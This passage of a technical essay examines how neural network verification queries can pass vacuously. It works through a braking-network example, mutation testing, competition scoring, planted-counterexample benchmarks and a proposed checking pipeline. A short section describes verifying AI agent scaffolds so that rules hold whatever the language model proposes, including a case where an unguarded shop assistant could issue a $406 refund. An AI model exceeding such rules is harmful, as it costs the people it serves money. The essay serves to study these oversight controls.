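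But free outputs can take values that no real network produces. The property for margins above 2 passes this test because two free numbers can differ by 3. The test also misses the error in the ACAS Xu query whose inputs are scaled but whose threshold is still 1,500, because a free score can exceed 1,500 even though a trained network's score almost never would.

### Asking the opposite query

The original query looks for an input in scope that violates Q. The opposite query looks for one that satisfies Q, so the last line of the braking network's query becomes y0 > y1. If the outputs are ordinary numbers, every input in scope satisfies either Q or its negation. So if both queries return UNSAT, either no inputs are in scope or their outputs are undefined.

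If a pass is sound, every input in scope solves the opposite query, so an engineer can run the network on one such input instead of using a solver. For example, at (0.1, 0.97) the braking network gives "brake" 0.87 and "continue" 0.6, so this input solves the opposite query. The solver is only necessary when nobody can find an input in scope or the network returns NaN.

The table shows the results of the three tests on six queries that originally returned "holds". It assumes that the solver is complete and follows floating-point comparison rules, and that ReLU propagates NaN. An UNSAT in any of the last three columns indicates a fault.

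| Query that returned "holds" | Goal removed | Outputs free | Opposite query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pass, speeds from 0.95 to 1 | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Swapped bounds on x0 | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| Property applies only to margins above 2 | UNSAT | SAT | UNSAT |
| NaN bias in the brake score | SAT | SAT | UNSAT |
| Q is "y0 > y1 or y0 ≤ y1" | SAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| Box in kilometres and kilometres per hour | SAT | SAT | SAT |

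The opposite query detects every problem that removing the goal detects, because it contains the same assertions and one more. Removing the goal is still useful for diagnosis. If the opposite query returns UNSAT but the query without a goal returns SAT, the region contains inputs and the problem is in the outputs.

The box in the wrong units gives the same results as the sound pass, so these tests don't detect the error. A person might still notice it, because the opposite query returns an input such as (0.01, 150), which is far outside the valid range. Tools should therefore print the input they find, not just "SAT".

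The three tests also miss some faults in the model file. If a tool reads the missing "continue" score as 0, all three return SAT. They also return SAT when a script compares a network with itself instead of with its compressed version.

### Altering the model or the property

An engineer can expose some of these remaining faults by deliberately breaking the network. Suppose the 0.5 in the "continue" score becomes 5. For inputs from 0 to 1, "continue" now scores at least 5 and "brake" at most 1, so the vehicle never brakes and the verifier should report "violated". With the box in kilometres, however, "brake" still scores at least 143.98 and "continue" at most 5.02. The verifier still reports "holds", which shows that the query does not reflect how the vehicle behaves.

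The same alteration can reveal that a script is passing one file to the solver under two names. If the engineer alters the compressed file, its "continue" score should differ from the original's by at least 4.4. If the solver still returns "holds" with a tolerance of 0.05, it never opened the compressed file.

Software engineers call this mutation testing, and call the altered versions mutants. The choice of mutant matters. Swapping the braking network's two outputs would not expose the box in kilometres, because "continue" would then get the enormous score and the verdict would correctly change to "violated". A very small change proves nothing either. If the 0.5 is raised to 0.54, the vehicle still brakes at all distances up to 0.2 and speeds of at least 0.95, so "holds" is still correct.

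Before running the verifier, an engineer should therefore find an input in the required region on which the mutant fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues follow a similar rule when they test programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. They label each damaged piece of work in advance, based on how they damaged it, and the program's response never affects the label. They point out that treating damage the program didn't notice as harmless can drive the measured error rate to zero.

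A mutant that fails everywhere won't reveal that a query's region is too small. Suppose the speeds are scaled correctly but the distance is in kilometres, so the query covers only 2 m instead of 20 m. Changing the 0.5 to 5 gives the expected "violated", so the mistake stays hidden. A better mutant adds 10·ReLU(x0 − 0.1) to the "continue" score. This changes nothing up to 10 m, but at 20 m it adds 1, enough to make the vehicle drive on at any speed. The faulty query still returns "holds" because it covers only distances up to 2 m.

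Changing the property can be just as informative. Instead of y0 > y1, the engineer can require the "brake" score to exceed the other score by more than a margin m, and raise m until the property fails. For the sound pass, it fails at m = 0.05. With swapped bounds or a NaN score, it still holds at m = 1,000, a larger margin than any sensible network could produce. With the box in kilometres, the provable margin is over 143, although the true margin never exceeds 0.5 on inputs from 0 to 1. Reporting the largest proven margin with each "holds" would take a few extra runs and would expose several faults.

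Hardware and software teams use mutation more systematically. Certora calls its vacuity check a poor measure of how much a specification covers and refers users to mutation testing instead. For a hardware design, Shashank tests each property against every mutant that behaves visibly differently from the original. If no property catches a mutant, the requirements don't constrain the line of the design that was changed. This isn't feasible for every weight of a large network because each mutant needs its own verification run. Many weights would also matter only for inputs outside the region. Testing a few mutants with known failures is more realistic.

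### How the competition credits a "holds"

Engineers often choose a verifier by its competition results. In VNN-COMP 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, a tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally don't know the correct verdict, so they accept a "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A vacuous query has no counterexample, so every sound tool that finished it would earn 10 points, and the instance would look like any other that the tools solved easily.

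A tool can also lose this credit when counterexamples are checked less strictly, as happened in the 2025 results. The organisers scored the tools once with an exact check on counterexamples, then again with a tolerance of one millionth, because some counterexamples that worked on one machine narrowly failed on another. With the tolerance, the number of UNSAT answers credited to SobolBox, which estimates output ranges by sampling, fell from 1,122 to 740. Its count of incorrect results, which also includes claimed violations without a counterexample, rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox's answers were the same in both scorings, but the tolerance made more of the other tools' counterexamples acceptable, and these refuted some of its UNSAT answers.

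One of the benchmarks, cersyve, contains neural safety certificates with the same two kinds of condition as the braking vehicle's barrier function, so a certificate with no safe states would pass. Nothing suggests that the benchmark's certificates lack safe states, but the scoring wouldn't reveal it if they did.

Two benchmarks have known answers. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable (some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true), and encoded each as a network. The network's first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and its second is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0. If the outputs could take any values, 1 and 0 would satisfy the query, so a "holds" result on one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas depends on the network.

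### Planted counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the other benchmark with known answers, *SoundnessBench*, by training networks to contain counterexamples at chosen places. They did this because comparing tools with one another can't expose a false claim if no tool can refute it. In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported verifying every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the claims later turned out to be unsound.

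The planted counterexamples had to be hard to find. Verifiers usually begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search that adjusts an input step by step to push the network towards a wrong answer. If the attack succeeds, the verifier reports the counterexample and never runs the code under test, which constructs proofs.

Zhou and colleagues gave random points random labels. For half of the points, they planted a counterexample by picking a location near the edge of the permitted region and training the network to give the wrong label there by a small margin. They also trained it to answer correctly at the points that attacks found, which conflicts with the first aim. No planted counterexample stayed hidden when each round of training used only the latest attack's results, so they kept the results from the last 300 rounds. Afterwards, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded the counterexamples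 those attacks found.

Of 260 counterexamples planted across 26 small networks, 206 remained. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every answer is "violated".

Three verifiers reported "holds" for instances with a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with its mean. Both tools calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which always treated the distance between neighbouring blocks as equal to the block size. The distance was different in these networks, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault. Comparing the two tools' results would not have exposed these errors, so agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code.

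The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which made 29 false claims, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the solver Gurobi, but the cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither supports vision transformers.

A clean result on this benchmark doesn't show that a verifier is sound. To test the benchmark's sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran the tools on four of the networks. When they shrank the tools' bounds, no false claim appeared until the bounds were at least 26% too narrow. When they made the tools discard random subproblems during branch and bound, the first false claim appeared at a discard rate of 38%. Much smaller faults would matter in practice.

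The benchmark tests verifiers, not the queries that users write. A verifier with a perfect score still returns "holds" when a query's bounds are swapped. But an engineer could use the same method to test a query, by training a copy of the network to fail at an input taken from the written requirement. If a sound verifier reports "holds" for the copy, either the query leaves out that input or the solver received a different file. This serves the same purpose as the extra term that made the vehicle drive on at 20 m, and it would work for networks too large to edit by hand.

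### What a proof certificate confirms

Some verifiers, including Marabou, can produce a checkable proof, or certificate, with an UNSAT answer. As Zhou and colleagues note, this approach is tied to a particular verifier, so it can't test most of the others.

With linear constraints, a certificate can be a short calculation that combines some of the assertions into a contradiction. For the sound braking pass, the calculation might start with the assertion y0 ≤ y1, which means x1 − x0 ≤ x0 + 0.5, so x1 is at most 2·x0 + 0.5. Because x0 is at most 0.2, x1 is at most 0.9, which contradicts the query's requirement that x1 be at least 0.95.

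For swapped bounds the calculation is shorter. The query requires x0 to be at least 0.2 and at most 0, so 0.2 ≤ 0.

A checker accepts both calculations because both are correct. Certificates would expose errors like the average-pooling fault, provided the checker didn't rely on the same library, but they would not detect a vacuous query.

A certificate does contain more information than the verdict, though. The calculation for swapped bounds doesn't use the network, which proves that the pass didn't depend on it. But a certificate can use the network's equations even when the pass doesn't depend on them. From x0 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.8, a solver could also derive that "brake" scores at least 0.8 and "continue" at most 0.5, and so refute y0 ≤ y1 through those equations. That certificate would look like evidence about the vehicle, even though the region is empty. The free-output test avoids this ambiguity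 because it removes the network before the solver looks for a proof.

### Measured rates

Several projects in 2026 measured how often a check passes something it should reject. The table lists their main figures.

| Source | Setting | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shashank | Four hardware designs, with assertions by language models | Violated requirements that the assertions certified | 56 of 244 (23%) |
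| Shashank | Ten programming tasks, with code and tests by the same model | Violations of the request that passed the tests | 33 of 33 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Checks on AI agents' finished work, after repairs | Damaged results accepted, using the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs | 0 of 209 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | The same checks | Damaged results accepted, using new kinds of damage | 23.3% |
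| Mei and Douglas | Mathematical statements in Lean, three collections | Statements labelled incorrect among those that passed all the applicable checks | 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% |

The 23% figure for hardware comes from a preprint whose single author also built the system it evaluates. The figure covers only requirements that a design actually violated, many because of planted defects, so it doesn't mean that 23% of all passes were false. It also isn't a vacuity rate, because most of the faulty assertions had the wrong timing or conditions, or resolved a conflict in the request differently from the reference version.

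Vacuity affected one design, a queue that stores data until another component collects it. The request included a rule that the sender must not add data when the queue is full. A language model turned this rule into an assumption, which made two of its properties vacuous.

Shashank's own system certified none of the 244 violations. It accepted a requirement only if two independently written formal versions of it agreed, given all the other requirements, and the solver had proved both versions of every other requirement. But on correct reference designs, this rule accepted only 31 of 104 formal versions without human review, compared with 92 when a proof alone was enough.

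The two results from Bhardwaj and colleagues show that mutation testing can understate a check's error rate. They found no errors in 209 trials, which by the usual statistics puts the true error rate below 1.8%. But they had repaired the checks using the same kinds of damage, so the result mainly showed that they had run out of useful tests. When they applied new kinds of damage and left the checks unchanged, the error rate rose to 23.3%. An engineer who tunes a braking query until it catches a fixed set of mutants should likewise expect more errors on new kinds of mutants.

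Mei and Douglas's figures are the lowest among the methods they compared. A single language-model judge accepted more incorrect statements, with rates of 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% on the same collections. Their stricter procedure also rejected many correct statements, including 45.1% of those in the first collection, which came from their own library.

None of these figures comes from neural network verification, and only the 1990s hardware estimate of about 20% gives vacuous passes as a share of all properties checked. VNN-COMP's overall statistics for 2025 include SAT answers, UNSAT answers and incorrect results, but have no category for vacuous passes. The benchmark files are public, so anyone could produce a first figure by running one free-output query, and running the network on one input in scope, for each of the 1,493 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN reported as UNSAT that year.

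## The order of the checks and what a pipeline should report

Each check depends on another passing first. There is no point in testing whether a speed lies in the valid range before confirming which input is the speed, or in comparing a network's outputs with those of the trained version if the file is the wrong one. Most of the checks also take far less time than the solver. A pipeline should therefore run them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

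### Nine steps

1. Parse the query and the model, and record the VNN-LIB and ONNX versions. A failure means that a file is faulty or that the tool is too old for it. This takes seconds at most, but it doesn't happen by itself. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model does not run the format's checker, so a program has to call it separately. The version matters because tools lag behind the format. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR's internal representation on part of the 13th operator set, although ONNX had reached its 18th by 2023.
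2. Match each declared network to a model file and compare types and shapes. A mismatch means that the query has no meaning for this model. The comparison needs only the model's declared inputs and outputs, so it is almost instant.
3. Confirm the identity of the files. The hash should match the model intended for deployment, and two files that are supposed to differ should differ. A failure means that the proof would be about another model. Hashing takes seconds, even for a large file.
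4. Scan the weights for NaN and infinity, then compare the model's outputs with those of the framework that trained it. A failure means that training or conversion damaged the model. The scan is one pass through the file, and the comparison takes two runs per test input.
5. Confirm that the input region lies in the valid range. A failure usually means wrong units, wrong scaling or inputs in the wrong order. For a box, the check takes one comparison per bound.
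6. Find an input in scope and run the network on it. If there is none, the property is vacuous. If the output violates Q, the input is already a counterexample and the solver isn't needed. An engineer who tried (0.2, 0.8) would refute the original braking property at this step. The search is quick for boxes and linear constraints but can be slow when P mentions outputs.
7. Run the solver, which may take anything from seconds to days. If it runs out of time, the result is "unknown".
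8. If the verdict is "holds", test whether it depends on the model. A "holds" that survives when it shouldn't means that the query is vacuous or covers the wrong inputs. The free-output query is small, but each altered network needs another full solver run.
9. Replay a counterexample through the network, or check the certificate for a "holds". A failure casts doubt on the solver or its rounding. A replay takes one run of the network, whereas a certificate takes longer the longer the proof is. Few tools produce certificates, and Roy and colleagues mention a standard format for them only as a proposal.

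Parts of this order could change. The free-output query needs neither the model nor a verdict, so running it before the solver could save a long run. The tests on altered networks must come after the solver returns "holds", because they check that verdict. After any repair, the pipeline should start again from the first step, because the new export has not been checked.

### Five faults and six checks

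The table applies six of these checks to five faults, each of which can produce an unreliable "holds". The wrong shape comes from the retrained network, which has a third output, "swerve", that the vehicle now uses but the old query doesn't mention. The file bound twice comes from the comparison between the original network and its compressed version. In the last column, the engineer changes the 0.5 in the "continue" score to 5 and expects "violated". The solver is complete and follows floating-point comparison rules.

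| Fault | Types and shapes | File identity | Finite weights | Valid range | Input in scope, run | Altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped bounds on x0 | – | – | – | – | caught | caught |
| Wrong shape | caught | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wrong units (km and km/h) | – | – | – | caught | – | caught |
| NaN bias in the brake score | – | – | caught | – | caught | caught |
| One file bound twice | – | caught | – | – | – | caught |

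Testing an altered network catches four of the five, but it doesn't replace the earlier checks because it comes after a full solver run, needs a second one, and doesn't identify the cause. The result also depends on the tool. With swapped bounds, interval propagation gives the altered network a lower bound of 0.8 − 5 = −4.2 for y0 − y1, so the verdict changes from "holds" to "unknown". This looks like the result for a healthy query, and only the search for an input in scope exposes the fault.

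Running the network on one input catches this NaN bias but can miss others, so it doesn't replace the scan of the weights. Suppose the NaN were in the "continue" score and the software's ReLU turned NaN into 0. At (0.1, 0.97), "brake" would then score 0.87 and "continue" 0, which looks like a correct decision.

The valid-range check misses the swapped bounds because 0.2 and 0 both lie between 0 and 1. Its result is correct, but only vacuously, because the box contains no inputs. The pipeline therefore also has to run the search for an input in scope.

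### More than two verdicts

A pipeline that reports only "holds" or "violated" has to put a missing output, an empty region and a genuine proof into one of those two categories. It needs at least five:

- error, when the files or the query fail one of the first five steps
- vacuous, when no input is in scope or no outputs could violate the property
- holds, with an input in scope and the network's output for it, printed so that a reader can spot a value such as a speed of 150
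- violated, with a counterexample that the pipeline has replayed
- unknown, when the solver or the search for an input runs out of time

Certora's verifier keeps its sanity checks separate from the main result. Each check appears under the rule it examines, and a failure puts a yellow icon on both the check and the rule. But the tool runs no sanity checks unless the user asks for them, so someone who has never heard of vacuity sees a vacuous rule reported as an ordinary pass. In an automated build, where nobody sees the icon, only "holds" with a witness should count as success by default.

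### The verdict levels of the Formal Context Protocol

Shashank's system for checking machine-written designs and code, FCP, has a finer scale. A hardware requirement reaches the top level, "assured", only if two solving engines prove it, some run triggers it, its assumptions leave the design free to act, and a second, independently written formal version is equivalent to the first.

If the proof succeeds but the second version differs, the level is "proved, disputed", and FCP attaches a behaviour on which the two versions differ. If the requirement belongs to a set that no design can satisfy, the level is "proved, conflicted". "Vacuous" covers tautologies and properties that nothing can trigger. A failure comes with a counterexample FCP has replayed in a simulator. Results the engines could not settle have their own labels and never count as proofs.

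Another level checks for assumptions that block the system's own behaviour, since assumptions should restrict only its surroundings. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the braking vehicle never hits an obstacle, and assumes that the distance never reaches 0. The vehicle's driving determines the distance, so the assumption removes exactly the runs in which the vehicle crashes. Many other runs remain, so a search for an input in scope still succeeds. FCP instead looks for a state that the system can reach but from which the assumptions permit no next input, and reports that state as evidence.

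This test doesn't replace the vacuity test. In Shashank's hardware study, the assumption that a sender never adds data to a full queue made two properties vacuous, but it passes this test because the sender can always wait.

FCP also handles AI agents, in which a language model proposes actions and an ordinary program, the scaffold, decides which of them to carry out. FCP places no constraints on the model's proposals. A rule is "enforced" if it holds whatever the model proposes, "delegated" if it holds only while the model's proposals comply with it, and "broken" otherwise.

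Shashank tried this on an assistant that handles returns for an online shop. With a scaffold that carried out every proposal, all the rules were delegated, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund on the first turn. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine rules that FCP could check. The ninth was part of a contradiction in the instructions. Shashank then planted eight bugs in the guarded scaffold. Six had no visible effect as long as the model followed the rules, so ordinary trial runs with such a model would have missed them.

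In a query about a network, a pass with the outputs left free is a warning. For an agent, it is the best result available, because the engineer is verifying the scaffold and wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. For example, if the braking vehicle had a separate emergency brake that acted at every distance up to 0.2, "the vehicle brakes" would hold whatever the network computed. This would be a safety result about the vehicle but no evidence about the network. A report should therefore name the component that the guarantee depends on.

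### Consistency and compatibility

Engineers who divide a system among several suppliers have long needed similar checks. In contract-based design, each part has a contract made up of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about the part itself. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) defines a contract's meaning as the set of environments the part may operate in and the set of implementations that fulfil the contract. A contract with no implementation is inconsistent, and one with no environment is incompatible.

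The braking query that required a distance of at least 2.0 and at most 0.2 corresponds to an incompatible contract, since no environment could supply such an input. A specification that required "brake" and "continue" each to score higher than the other at (0.1, 0.9) would be inconsistent. Inconsistency is less dangerous for a verifier's user than incompatibility, because every network fails the check, so somebody investigates.

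Checking a list of requirements all at once can hide an incompatible one. When Benveniste and colleagues combine contracts that apply to the same part, the result accepts any environment that at least one of them accepts. A list of 100 requirements therefore counts as compatible even if 99 of them accept no environment, so each requirement needs its own check.

Checks based on these definitions can also pass vacuously. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) describes one framework that treats every component as a set of behaviours. An environment is legal if all its behaviours satisfy the assumption. A component with no behaviours meets that condition for every contract, even one whose assumption is impossible, so a compatibility check has to exclude such components. Another framework in the same slides requires components to accept every input in every state, which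 rules out components with no behaviours.

### Objections to the procedure

Some of these checks are as hard as verification. Finding an input that satisfies a condition on the outputs is NP-complete, and FCP's search for a blocked state is harder in form than an ordinary query, because it must find a state for which every input fails. But most network queries use boxes, where the search is trivial. If a search runs out of time, the pipeline reports "unknown". In Shashank's hardware study, the typical proof took under a second and a complete run took 6 to 26 minutes per design. Human review was the larger burden, with 8 to 27 decisions to check for each set of formal requirements.

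The checks can also contain mistakes. An early version of FCP pooled the assumptions of two formal versions before comparing them, and so certified four violated requirements. A later comparison with a reference definition exposed three faults in its compiler. Since anyone can test an input that a check returns, the main risk is a check that silently passes everything. A team can guard against this by running the pipeline on the five faults in the table after every update and confirming that it rejects each one.

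False alarms are a more serious practical problem. Certora's advanced mode flags the assertion "if x is below 5, then x is at least 0" when x is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. The assertion is true and probably harmless. Shashank first tried a simple definition of conflicting requirements and got dozens of reported conflicts in a specification that had none. Some vacuous passes are intended, as with the speed-limited shuttle. If the recorded reason includes the limit, the pipeline can accept the result while the limit stays at 0.5 and reject it once someone raises the limit.

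A mistaken but satisfiable specification can pass every check, and no refinement of the procedure solves this problem. For example, the braking query with 0.95 typed instead of 0.8 passes them all. FCP failed in a similar way on a gift card program. The request set a $500 cap but didn't make clear whether a $5 bonus counted towards it. Two independent formal versions and three language models' programs all counted the bonus, contrary to the literal reading, and FCP certified three violations.

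Shashank responded by adding a formal version that uses the other reading of an ambiguous phrase and sending any requirement it affects to the author. This removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A revised rule held back only three correct ones, although Shashank wrote it after seeing the results. The method helps only with phrases that someone has already noticed are ambiguous, so it does not catch typing errors.

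### Who should run the checks

Solver developers are well placed to add checks, because every query passes through their tools and one change protects all their users. The solver also receives the final files, after any translation. However, UNSAT is the correct answer for an empty region under VNN-LIB 2.0, and a solver can't determine whether an empty region is deliberate. It also has no information about units. Alberti and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB doesn't specify how a program transforms inputs before the network receives them.

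A specification language can record that information. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0, which few people would review with care. A language such as Vehicle or CAISAR keeps the property short, connects it to the dataset and can generate the extra queries automatically. But this protects only people who use the language, and a translator can introduce new mismatches.

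Only the user knows what the requirement was supposed to cover. At present users also have to do much of the other work, such as calling ONNX's checker, switching on Certora's sanity checks and, as Alberti and colleagues complain, working out which verifier suits their problem. People forget optional steps, particularly when they already have the result they wanted.

Each check should be done where the information it needs is available. The solver should check types and shapes, and report an empty region instead of just "holds". The language should check units, valid ranges and dataset sizes. The user should supply the reasons for any intended vacuity and a few known inputs, such as (0.2, 0.8), that must be in scope. If a team writes VNN-LIB by hand, without the language, the script that calls the solver has to do the language's checks.

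### Standards and guidance in 2026

Regulators could settle part of this by requiring evidence that a proof is not vacuous, but the main aviation standard for machine learning was still unfinished in mid-2026. A joint committee of two standards bodies has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019, and the standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By that month the date had slipped to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The standard will address formal methods, a topic of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) video series. Until the final text appears, nobody can cite it as requiring or omitting a vacuity check.

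The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) second concept paper on machine learning gives guidance, not yet binding, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which describes a project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, reports that formal methods can help to assess several of the paper's objectives, including stability and robustness. By design, it recommends no specific methods or tools, so it doesn't prescribe a procedure like the one above. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a rulemaking task that will build on the concept paper and include a public consultation, where verification researchers could propose such a procedure.

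For cars, ELISA lists a published specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, and a draft, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Qualifying a tool means showing that people can rely on it for a particular job. Qualification would help guard against an unsound verifier, but a tool that works correctly can still produce a vacuous pass.

The working group on a safety-related profile of ONNX, known as SONNX, is addressing a different gap, the lack of precise definitions for the format's operators. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation defined convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula. Jenn presented the group's first results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference. Critical Software, a participating company, is working on precise definitions of operators and on tracing an implementation back to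 its model. One offshoot, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers a small set of operators.

A finished profile would give the fourth step a fixed reference for what a converted model should compute, but it would not establish that a query has any input in scope. For now, a team that needs that assurance has to write it into its own verification plan, for instance by accepting a "holds" result only if it comes with an in-scope input, the network's output for that input and the model's hash.
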